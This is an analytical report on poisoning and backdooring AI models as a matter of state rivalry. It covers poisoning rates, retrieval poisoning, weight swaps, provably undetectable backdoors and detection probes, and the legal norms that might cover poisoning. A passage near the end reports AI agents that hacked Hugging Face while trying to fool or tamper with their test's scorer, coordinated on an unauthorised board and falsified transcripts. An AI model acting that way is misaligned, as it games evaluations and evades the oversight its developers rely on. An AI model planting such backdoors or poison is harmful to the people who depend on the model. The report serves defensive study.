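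Fine-tuning is the later, smaller stage in which a developer trains the model for a particular job or teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Most fine-tuning data is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider or a break-in. But some developers train their models on users' ratings, and a group of users could deliberately rate bad answers highly.

An attacker who does get in needs relatively few examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal made a backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Poisoning can also achieve milder aims. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an experiment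 in which poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the share of negative answers on a chosen subject from zero to 40%.

Whether such backdoors last depends on what the developer does next. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a further round of clean training on human preferences switched the backdoor off. When Hu and colleagues put their poisoned agents through the same kind of training, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Their backdoor came from pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but the models and tasks also differed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

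### Documents a model looks up

Many chatbots search the web, or an organisation's own files, before they answer. An attacker who plants a false document there can change the answers without affecting training. This takes no break-in on the public web, but in a ministry's internal archive the attacker must have or steal permission to write files.

This method resembles an input attack, because it leaves the model unchanged. It counts as poisoning here because the attacker corrupts a source that the system relies on, and so misleads everyone who asks about the subject. It usually biases answers on one topic. The bias can take effect within days, but it ends when someone removes the document or blocks the site.

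The British think tank Demos tested how often this happens with claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, founded by the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and about 52% rebutted them outright.

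### The weights

An attacker with access to the weights can poison a model without touching its training data. Banerjee and Aarne think crude edits are a poor choice, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and would see a sudden drop in performance. They worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. A swap could produce any of the effects described above, and the attacker could test the poisoned version before planting it. But it requires one of the deepest break-ins, into the place where a developer keeps its most valuable property. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, an attacker could instead publish a doctored copy and hope that the target installs it.

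Without a break-in or an insider, an attacker therefore usually has little control. Whyte's puzzle of whether an intruder is spying or poisoning can arise with private training data, internal documents and weights, but not with the public web, where there is no intruder.

### What states have done so far

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly recycle Russian state media, and their operators seem to expect few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time, as the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* recounts.

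That figure comes from questions about stories the network had pushed, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a small test and found little evidence that Russia was manipulating the models. They thought chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites mainly when no better source had covered the subject.

Later evidence supports both sides to some extent. An audit in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take their training text. Some models have therefore probably trained on it, though its presence in the archive does not show that it changed their answers. Some developers now take precautions. The language technology company Tilde filters the network's sites out of its training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains.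 GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on subjects with little mainstream coverage, and both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers. The choice of subjects guaranteed a high figure, but the result also shows why the two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can look for gaps in coverage and fill them.

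The strongest evidence of intent is a leak of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm that the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned over Kremlin disinformation. Bloomberg reported on the documents in June 2026, and InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises the investigation. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots with imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks. One project was to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany. Another produced at least three sites resembling Wikipedia for Armenia before the hosting company blocked them. These are a contractor's plans, and contractors exaggerate to win business, but they show that people working for the Kremlin have set out to influence AI systems as well as human readers.

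No state is publicly confirmed to have broken into a rival's systems to corrupt training data, plant a backdoor in a model or swap its weights. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for most weapons, because a good backdoor is meant to stay hidden and few victims may have looked for one. States have sabotaged other technology that mattered to their rivals, as Stuxnet showed. Banerjee and Aarne expect them to do the same to AI once it is central to weapons and weapons development.

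Whyte's second step is therefore convincing about motive but less so about means. A state can slightly shift what chatbots say about obscure subjects with few resources, and with good enough access it could probably do much more harm. His own examples, such as corrupting NATO's analysis of troop movements, would require that access.

### Four borderline cases

Several practices resemble poisoning in some respects but not in others. The most common is seeding the public web, which is not done only by governments. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm VisionHeight described a network of fake local news sites, with names like "Peach State Bulletin", aimed at elections in at least 14 American states. Johnson (2026) reported in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* that the pages contained hundreds of slightly varied statements that a given candidate was the stronger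 choice on housing, taxes or some other issue. The sites specifically allowed access to the crawlers of major American AI companies, and the AI search engine Perplexity cited one of the sites as its first source. VisionHeight did not say who was responsible. The operators published the text on their own sites, where the AI companies' crawlers collected it, and did not alter anyone else's files.

A company may also corrupt its own data to spoil it for thieves. Mapmakers long ago drew streets that did not exist so they could recognise copies of their maps. In January 2026, researchers in China and Singapore proposed a more aggressive version called AURA, for databases of linked facts that AI systems consult. It mixes plausible falsehoods into the database and gives authorised users a secret key that filters them out, so an AI system that uses a stolen copy without the key gives wrong answers.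 The owner has changed only its own property, and the falsehoods do no harm unless somebody steals the database. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, though, a government may rely on the spoiled copy.

Activists also poison training data. Nightshade, a tool that a University of Chicago team released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice. An image generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns false associations, for example that dogs look like cats. The team wanted to make it costly for companies to train on artists' work without permission. The anonymous organisers of Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, oppose advanced AI and ask website owners to serve corrupted material to AI companies' crawlers. The activists know that the material may end up in many models, including ones that governments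 use, but they don't choose which.

In the last case, someone plants a backdoor and never triggers it. Nobody has publicly reported finding a state's backdoor in an AI model, but ordinary software offers a close parallel. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux computers use. A contributor had inserted it after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. There is no public sign that anyone used it, and the contributor's identity is still unknown. A dormant backdoor in a model would resemble pre-positioning, except that defenders can end pre-positioning by removing the intruder. The backdoor would remain in every copy of the model, possibly long after the people who planted it had lost interest.

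## Telling spying from poisoning after a break-in

Spies and saboteurs need the same access to a network, so defenders had trouble telling them apart long before they had AI models to protect. In his third step, Whyte builds on this problem by arguing that tampering with AI is even harder to recognise and may look less aggressive than ordinary spying. He is largely right about the difficulty, but the same uncertainty can also make ordinary spying look like sabotage, a case his reimagined Stuxnet does not cover.

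### The same access for spying and for attack

A powerful cyber attack has to fit its target. The makers of Stuxnet spent months, if not years, studying Iranian systems, and their code would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges. The hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 also spent a long time on reconnaissance. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, point out that a state can build a missile at home but has to do much of the preparation for a cyber attack inside the other side's network. The victim may therefore find the intruder before any damage is done, and have to guess what the intruder was there to do.

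There are some clues to whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack, but none is reliable. Traffic between an intruder and a planted program may increase before an attack, but it may also increase during routine collection. An intruder in a power station's control system is more likely to be planning damage than one in a foreign ministry's email. An intruder's purpose can also change, and there is some evidence that the hackers behind the 2015 blackout began as spies and only later decided to attack. A government's promise that it was only spying would therefore not be very believable, and to make the promise it would have to reveal which networks it had entered.

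Buchanan and Cunningham examined whether this ambiguity could start a war. Suppose two military aircraft collide, a crisis follows, and both governments search their networks more closely than usual. One finds an intruder in the system its commanders use to direct their forces. Investigating and removing the intruder would take time, and the leaders might decide to use force instead, while the system still works. They already distrust the other side, so they may assume the worst about the intrusion. Their surprise may turn to anger, which tends to make people more willing to take risks. The specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may not be part of the discussion. Buchanan and Cunningham call this inadvertent escalation, because the intruder may have wanted only information.

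Leaders might also hold back because they doubt the attack would do much damage or because the dispute is not worth a war. Surveys, simulations and studies of past incidents have found little connection between cyber attacks and escalation. But as of 2020, great powers had not faced a military crisis with each other since acquiring these capabilities, so this research could not cover the case that most worried Buchanan and Cunningham.

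They looked instead at how American and Chinese officials had treated intrusions. Ambiguous break-ins had alarmed the Americans. In 1998, during a period of tension with Iraq, hackers entered the US military's logistics and communications networks. The general in charge of information operations feared that the hackers could disrupt a deployment. Investigators traced the break-in to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. When Russian hackers entered unclassified American networks in 1998 and 1999, the deputy secretary of defence told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war".

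The Obama administration tried to manage the risk from its own operations with a secret directive in 2012. The directive required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, even one meant only to collect intelligence. In 2018 the Trump administration gave military commanders more freedom.

Chinese military writers also knew how easily spying can become an attack. In a 2013 strategy text from China's Academy of Military Science, they wrote that an operator can switch from one to the other by pressing a key. But they thought reconnaissance was unlikely to start a crisis, and Buchanan and Cunningham found little sign that Chinese planners worried about having their spies mistaken for attackers. The two countries also had no hotline for military cyber incidents, only one for cybercrime and a general defence line. Buchanan and Cunningham concluded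 that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed". They admitted that the same evidence could support the opposite view, because a small danger might explain why both governments seemed relaxed.

### How US agencies read Volt Typhoon

Investigators can sometimes infer intent with more confidence. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024, gives American agencies' assessment of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had entered infrastructure networks. The agencies had "high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning itself for disruption, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage.

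The targets were mainly communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam. Several were small. A water utility has few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want, but its pumps and valves could matter a lot in a war.

The group's behaviour supported the same conclusion. Once it had working passwords, it did very little except explore the network and return for newer passwords. In one case it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, and it kept access to some victims for at least five. It also tested whether it could get into industrial control systems, and succeeded in one confirmed case. Security companies saw it take almost nothing that would interest a spy, even after years inside a network, so it was probably not there to steal business documents.

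The German think tank Interface looks for similar signs in *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), and also considers the intruder's tools. A spy who wants to read email doesn't need a program that wipes disks or is built for industrial machinery. Even so, Interface considers it "often impossible" to establish whether disruption is the goal, partly because the goal can change during an operation. The case against Volt Typhoon is stronger than most because its targets, its behaviour and remarks that Chinese officials reportedly made later all point to disruption.

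This reasoning works much less well for a break-in at an AI company. The agencies could rule out ordinary espionage partly because there was so little worth stealing. An AI company's training data and model weights are extremely valuable to a spy, so an intruder's interest in them doesn't indicate sabotage. Copying them doesn't rule out poisoning either, because a careful poisoner would also want a copy.

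### What changes when the target is a model

An attacker who knows a model's training data, design and weights can tailor poisoned data or deceptive inputs to it. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) therefore recommends treating any threat to the confidentiality of data and algorithms as a threat to the integrity of the systems built with them.

In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a corrupted coding model, the Chinese operatives first break into the AI company and study the filters it uses to remove suspicious text from its training data. They then use what they learned to fill public code repositories with text that will pass the filters, and the company collects it for its next model. The break-in itself is pure espionage, because the operatives copy information and change nothing. An investigator who finds only signs of copying in the logs has read them correctly,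 but the poison arrives later, through the public web.

Delay makes the investigation harder, because poisoned data has no effect until the developer trains a model on it, and a backdoor may then stay inactive much longer until it is triggered. In the same scenario, researchers discover the backdoor nine months after the company releases the model. By then a real company may have deleted the relevant logs or retrained the model several times, and few people would connect one bad answer to a break-in from the previous year.

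A model can also have a serious flaw that nobody planted. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found one in a Cylance antivirus product that used machine learning to separate malicious files from harmless ones. The model had learned to associate certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When the researchers added those characters to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84% of them as harmless. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the flaw as a universal bypass and said it had fixed the problem.

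An attacker can create almost the same weakness on purpose. Hoffman cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with 1% of the training data for a malware detector. The detector then let through 97% of the malicious files that carried a mark the researchers had chosen. A developer who found such a weakness after a break-in might not be able to tell from the model's behaviour alone whether the intruder had planted it. Models can also get worse without interference, because the world changes and their training data becomes out of date.

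So a victim may react too little or too much. Like the defenders in Whyte's version of Stuxnet, it may underreact because nothing looks aggressive. Hoffman worries that it will overreact. If a state copies a rival's defensive model to learn from it, the rival may fear that the copy has exposed a fatal flaw and treat the espionage as preparation for an attack. Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case rather than a prediction, but it seems more likely the more a country depends on the model. On this view, AI makes poisoning look more innocent and spying more threatening, which weakens Whyte's suggestion that tampering will seem the milder of the two.

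### What a developer can check

The developer in the earlier example, whose intruder spent three weeks in the data store and could read and change the files, would probably start with the access logs. If they are complete and contain no changes to the training files, the intruder almost certainly didn't poison those files directly. An unexplained change would be the best available sign of poisoning. But capable intruders can make logs misleading. Volt Typhoon used real employees' accounts, sometimes apparently only during working hours, and selectively deleted log entries. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping logs that nobody can edit and requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset.

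Tampering is harder to hide from a check of file fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. If the developer stored the original fingerprints somewhere the intruder could not reach, it can recalculate them, compare the two sets, and find every file that has changed. This would also reveal whether someone had replaced a finished model's weights.

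But the method detects only changes made after the developer took the fingerprint, so text that was already poisoned when it arrived from the web will match. It also doesn't work well during training, because the weights are constantly changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Staff also change datasets for legitimate reasons, such as removing duplicates or correcting labels. Unless they recorded each change, the developer may have a long list of altered files and no way to tell which alterations were hostile.

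The developer could also retrain the model on a copy of the data from before the break-in. This may solve the practical problem without showing what the intruder did, but it is expensive and helps only if the older copy is clean. Comparing the retrained model with the original is a poor test for tampering, because training involves random choices and two untampered runs on the same data can produce different models. An auditor could in principle check a run if the developer had saved the weights, data and random choices at every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to require an impractical amount of storage.

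If the older copy is missing or suspect, the developer has to search the training data itself for poison. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be for a model with five trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. They assume that 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the training text.

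This calculation probably understates how many poisoned documents an attacker would need, because the 250-document figure comes from much smaller models that learned to produce gibberish. It also overstates how well the filter works, because it assumes that the filter never flags harmless text. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text, the developer would have to look through a trillion harmless tokens, with about one poisoned token for every 3,500 of them. A developer who knows which files the intruder could reach has far less text to search.

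Some poison is hard to recognise even in a small search. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. Researchers gave a language model the suspect data and told it exactly how the attack worked, but it still failed to remove the poisoned examples. In another experiment, a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from its training data, which contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

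The last option is to scan the finished model for backdoors. Since testers rarely know the trigger, looking inside the model works better than asking it questions. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Banerjee and Aarne cite, Anthropic researchers built simple detectors that read the internal activity of models they had backdoored themselves. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the best detectors rated the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99% of the time. These detectors notice a backdoor as it activates, so they could help guard a model in use, but they would not find a dormant backdoor whose trigger the testers don't have. The researchers also knew which models had backdoors, which a developer would not know after a break-in.

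### Backdoors that nobody can detect

There is also a theoretical limit to what any scan can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as fraudulent and legitimate payments. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, they proved that a dishonest contractor hired to train a classifier can add a backdoor that the client has no practical way to detect.

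One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the model. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. A client who can only submit inputs and see the results would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. This works for any classifier, but a client who can inspect the model's internals might notice the check.

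Another construction hides the backdoor even from a client who can examine the weights and all the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of machine learning called learning over random features. The model puts each input through randomly chosen calculations and learns only how to combine the results. The trainer uses the agreed data and training method but secretly rigs the random choices. Every file fingerprint would match, and searching the data would not reveal the backdoor, because the data is unaltered.

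Both results rest on the standard cryptographic assumption that some mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. They also assume that the attacker controls the training, or at least its randomness. The proofs do not cover an intruder who only slips documents into a dataset, who has much less control. An intruder who takes over the training program or replaces the finished weights comes closer to what the proofs assume. The proofs concern classifiers, and the more powerful construction covers only random features, so it does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

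The results mean that no general scan can certify every model as clean. That may matter less if a developer can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2025) showed that this is possible for some tasks, where the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns.

### How much a clean search should reassure

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose 5% of intruders who get into AI developers' data stores are there to poison the data and the rest are spies. Among 1,000 intruders, there would be 50 poisoners and 950 spies.

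The developer learns that its own intruder had permission to change files. A poisoner needs this permission, so all 50 would have it. Suppose half the spies would have it too, because the account they stole came with it. That leaves 50 poisoners and 475 spies, and the chance that this intruder is a poisoner rises from 5% to about 9.5%.

The developer then searches the model using a method that detects tampering 60% of the time, and finds none. The search would have exposed 30 of the 50 poisoners and missed 20.

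| What the developer knows | Poisoners | Spies | Chance of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a break-in | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| The intruder could change files | 50 | 475 | 9.5% |
| A search found no tampering | 20 | 475 | 4.0% |

Finding no tampering therefore barely changes the developer's estimate of the chance of poisoning. To bring that chance below 1%, the search would have to catch more than 90% of tampering. Repeating the same search would not help much, because it would probably miss the same tampering. If the search wrongly reported tampering in 5% of untouched datasets, even a positive result would raise the chance of poisoning only to about 56%.

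A company might accept a 4% risk that a chatbot it uses to draft letters has been poisoned. But a defence ministry would have good reason to retrain or replace a model that helps identify incoming missiles, even without finding out what the intruder did, because an adversary with a backdoor could choose when the model fails. A spy who only copies files can therefore cause some of the same harm as poisoning, since the victim may stop trusting a model that works well. Yet 4% is far too low to justify accusing another government of sabotage, so the ministry might stop using the model without blaming anyone.

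Precautions can make some of this doubt easier to manage. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another, so that an attacker would have to compromise more than one. A ministry can also limit what a model may do by itself and monitor its output. These precautions take time to set up, and a government that discovers the break-in during a crisis may not have any in place. Hoffman fears that it would then assume the worst, because it could not quickly tell whether its defences still worked. Buchanan and Cunningham note that ambiguity can also help leaders who want restraint, because they can point out that the intruder may only have been spying.

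### Reading the attacker's own records

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had meant to isolate them from one another. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Someone who knew only about the break-in might reasonably have suspected theft, or an attempt to tamper with files that developers download.

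Investigators learned much more about the motive because they could read what the agents had written. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They describe the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

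METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked, although stealing the answers was the more obvious explanation. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers to all their tasks. They thought they couldn't use these answers because the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, but they were wrong about this. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and the attack grew out of this work.

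The intruders' immediate goal was therefore to obtain information, as a spy would, but they wanted it so they could corrupt the test. Even with an unusually good record of their reasoning, the break-in is hard to classify as either spying or tampering.

Both the records and the investigation had weaknesses. The agents had studied how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity and gave the company the right to remove confidential information. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators' main model for this work, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident. OpenAI separately brought in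 the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings in OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Despite these problems, the messages are far better evidence of motive than anything Hugging Face could have found in its own logs. A government that discovers a foreign intruder will rarely be given such records, and would usually have to break into the attacker's network to read the plans there. Hoffman expected AI to give defenders more reasons to do this. The other government may then discover the intrusion and face the same question about what the intruder wanted.

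## Where a tighter definition could draw the line

Whyte expected strategists to separate espionage from poisoning. A definition that does so could depend on what the intruder did, which system they did it to, how much harm followed or what they wanted. Diplomats, lawyers and researchers have tried all four approaches, though mostly with banks, power grids and ordinary software in mind. Each gives a bad result in at least one important case. The most defensible wording bans altering data but protects only certain models, and it still leaves out some of the most likely forms of poisoning.

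### Reading allowed, altering forbidden

The simplest rule would tolerate reading a rival's data and forbid changing it. This is a difference of kind, which Schelling thought a tacit limit needed. Criminal law already separates the two acts. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime addresses illegal access in one article and interference with data in another, as the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes. But the convention requires its members to make both acts crimes, and it covers what governments should prosecute rather than what their own spies may do.

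The closest equivalent between states is a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017), in *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, asked the G20 to agree that governments must neither deliberately corrupt the "data and algorithms" of banks and other financial institutions nor knowingly help anyone else to do so. The ban would apply "wherever they are stored or when in transit", in war as well as in peacetime. States would also promise to respond promptly to other states' requests for help in stopping manipulation by their citizens or from their territory. The proposal does not mention AI, but a bank's fraud-detection model is presumably an algorithm, so the ban would cover poisoning it.

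Maurer and colleagues chose integrity because they thought corrupted records would do more damage than stolen ones and would be harder to repair than an outage. According to a 2017 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability*, slow corruption of accounts is hard to spot and spreads to the backups, so the longer it lasts, the fewer clean copies remain. A developer that doesn't know when an intruder first reached its training data has the same problem.

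Maurer and colleagues deliberately left espionage out of their proposed agreement. Intelligence agencies read bank records to trace weapons proliferation, terrorist funding and money laundering, and Maurer's group thought that banning this would make the agreement impossible to adopt or hard to take seriously. They had therefore drawn roughly the distinction Whyte had in mind, for one industry, three years before his article.

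The G20 did not take it up. At its Hamburg summit in July, the G20 (2017) acknowledged that the malicious use of technology could endanger financial stability and welcomed a review of existing regulation, but made no promises about its members' own operations. In 2018 two members of Congress and an industry council asked the Trump administration to seek a G20 statement on protecting the financial system. Two years later, Maurer and Nelson (2020) were still asking for such a statement in *International Strategy to Better Protect the Financial System Against Cyber Threats*.

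States had nevertheless mostly behaved as if the rule existed. Maurer and Nelson reviewed major incidents from 2011 to 2020 and found no public evidence that a state had manipulated financial data, apart from North Korean disk-wiping attacks on institutions in South Korea and Chile. States likely held back out of self-interest, because one bank's failure can spread around the world and hurt the attacker too. That motive is stronger for a coding model that companies everywhere use than for a rival's military AI, where it is much weaker because most of the damage would fall on the rival.

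The proposal would forbid states from secretly installing "payloads capable of affecting the integrity of the financial data". Read literally, this would ban much of the espionage that the proposal is meant to leave alone, because a lot of ordinary spying software lets its operator run any command, including one that changes a file. An earlier version, which Richard Clarke and Robert Knake published in 2010, also banned altering financial data, but the only preparation it named was planting logic bombs, pieces of hidden code that do damage when a set condition occurs. That wording does not cover most spying software, so an intruder could keep a general-purpose tool in place and break the rule only when using it to alter records.

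Sander (2019), in *The Sound of Silence*, takes a similar approach to the whole field and separates attacks from espionage by whether the payload is destructive. Sander counts altering information as an attack, which would put poisoning on the forbidden side, but a general-purpose tool can serve either purpose. Maurer and colleagues recognized this difficulty and left open whether anyone could develop techniques to tell intrusions for gathering intelligence from those that could also corrupt data.

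### Tampering with products

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Norm Package Singapore* (2018) also forbids an act, but the ban covers tampering with products instead of data. The commission was an international group of former officials and other experts. Under its norm, states and others "should not tamper with products and services in development and production", or let anyone else do so, if this "may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace".

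The norm fits poisoned models surprisingly well. The commission was worried about weaknesses inserted during design, manufacture or an update, before the product reaches its users, and noted that the time between inserting a weakness and using it can vary. A backdoor in a model works the same way. The commission's examples of key products include operating systems, industrial controls and widely used consumer applications, and the list could easily be extended to a popular AI model.

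But the norm covers only products in development and production, so it probably doesn't apply to a false document that a finished chatbot looks up. It also includes a condition about substantial impairment. Global Partners Digital (2019), a digital rights organisation, asked the commission to delete that condition because it could seem to permit tampering that fell short of it.

The commission included the condition to leave room for targeted operations, and gave the example of intercepting and altering a few devices "to facilitate military espionage or criminal investigations". The norm therefore separates wide tampering from narrow tampering, whatever the purpose. It would probably forbid an operation like SolarWinds, in which spies altered a product that went to thousands of customers. It might permit a state to poison a model that a single foreign ministry had trained for its own use,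 because that would pose little risk to the internet's stability. Whyte's distinction would give the opposite answer in both cases.

### Protected systems

Another approach is to list systems that states must leave alone. The United Nations expert group did this in 2015 with a voluntary norm on critical infrastructure. Under that norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaks their obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or "otherwise impairs the use and operation" of it to serve the public.

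The norm does not mention AI models or training data. A model that balances the load on a power grid would presumably count as part of the grid. The company that trained it might not count as critical infrastructure, although the United States lists information technology among its critical sectors. The norm also requires damage or impairment, and a dormant backdoor in the grid's model has not yet impaired anything. Because the norm refers to services to the public, it fits military systems poorly and probably would not cover Whyte's NATO example.

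States also disagree about what counts as critical infrastructure. Interface points out that Germany's legal definition for cybersecurity covers only some hospitals, so someone who followed the norm and German law literally could conclude that disrupting a smaller hospital was acceptable. Many countries do not publish their lists of critical infrastructure, so an adversary can hardly know which targets are off limits.

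A second UN norm from 2015 comes closer to covering poisoning. Under it, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain for digital products, and should seek to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. A backdoor in a model is a hidden function. Training data is less obviously a product, but it is part of the supply chain for one. The norm's weakness is that it mainly concerns prevention and doesn't plainly commit states to refrain from planting hidden functions themselves. A government could also argue that the hidden functions it planted were not "harmful".

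Rules about targets can be clear when the target is narrow. A third UN norm tells states not to harm the information systems of authorised emergency response teams, the specialists who help victims of cyber attacks. Few people would have trouble deciding whether an operation had harmed those systems. AI is harder to protect with such a rule because the same commercial model may help one customer write advertisements and another check the software in a warship. Singapore's suggestion at the UN may fit AI better. It proposed special protection for information systems that private companies own and operate across borders, with all states sharing responsibility for them. A model with customers in a hundred countries matches that description, although Singapore was not talking about AI.

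A target list has a more basic limitation for Whyte's purposes, because it restricts where intruders may go but not what they may do there. Unless the list also names a forbidden act, it will either ban espionage against the protected systems or permit poisoning everywhere else. Maurer and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they asked how states could renounce one specific activity without seeming to tolerate others.

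### Loss of function and other legal thresholds

International law judges a cyber operation largely by its effects. Three prohibitions matter most in peacetime, and poisoning fits awkwardly under all of them.

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers on it. The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that a remote operation can violate sovereignty if it makes equipment stop working, even without physical damage. They disagreed about how serious this loss of function had to be. Some thought the equipment must need parts repaired or replaced, while others thought having to reinstall software was enough. They could not agree on whether an operation that causes no loss of function violates sovereignty, even if it alters stored data or makes a program behave differently.

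A poisoned model usually falls into this disputed area. It still runs and answers most questions correctly, so in one sense it has lost nothing. But if a missile-warning model fails to report any missile with a certain marking, it no longer does the job its owner built it for, and the owner will have to retrain it. The second view seems more sensible, because a warning system that fails only when an enemy wants it to is worse than one that is visibly broken. Governments have not settled the point. Maurer and Nelson, drawing on earlier work by Maurer and the international lawyer Michael Schmitt, put the manipulation of financial data in the same disputed area.

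An operation can also violate sovereignty by interfering with work that only governments do. Maurer and Nelson think this rule would clearly protect a state's tax data but perhaps not the records of a state-owned bank. By the same reasoning, a state would find it easier to object if someone poisoned its defence ministry's model than if someone poisoned a private company's.

Some states doubt that sovereignty gives rise to a separate rule. Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said in 2018 that current international law contained no specific ban on violating sovereignty through networks, beyond the ban on intervention. By contrast, the French armed forces ministry said in 2019 that an unauthorised intrusion into French systems could itself breach French sovereignty.

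Neither position separates espionage from poisoning. On the French view, a spy who breaks into a system and a poisoner who changes its data may both have breached sovereignty. On the British view, neither has, and the poisoner has broken the law only if the operation amounts to a more serious violation. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of an agent who enters a country and uses a USB stick to put malware on a computer there. This violates sovereignty even if, as Interface adds, the malware only copies the medical records of the country's leader. Yet poisoning the same computer from abroad might not violate sovereignty.

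The ban on intervention applies when one state uses coercion in matters that another is entitled to decide for itself. The standard example is changing the results of an election. Maurer and Nelson give the example of corrupting the data behind a state pension system to force a government to change its policy. Secret poisoning is harder to classify as coercion, since a government cannot give in to pressure it doesn't know about. The best reply is that a state can also coerce by taking a decision out of another government's hands. An adversary might do that by secretly steering the model a ministry uses to set interest rates.

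Two American law professors, Gary Corn (formerly the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command) and Eric Talbot Jensen, apply these rules to data poisoning in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024). They conclude that the United States could sometimes lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They think legality depends mainly on the attacker's aim, rather than on the corruption itself or on whether the data is public or private. Poisoning meant to dictate China's actions, or to deprive it of some protected right, might be unlawful intervention, while a carefully designed operation to slow its research might break no rule. They add that they are not recommending such operations.

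Corn and Jensen also think poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force. This third prohibition has usually been applied to operations with effects like those of conventional weapons. A poisoned targeting model that led an army to kill civilians would be a strong candidate, but most poisoning would have far less severe effects. Some governments are willing to consider harm that isn't physical. The Netherlands said in 2019 that it could not rule out treating an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact as a use of force. Wright had argued that operations against the stability of the British financial system must surely count as intervention, and Australia later agreed.

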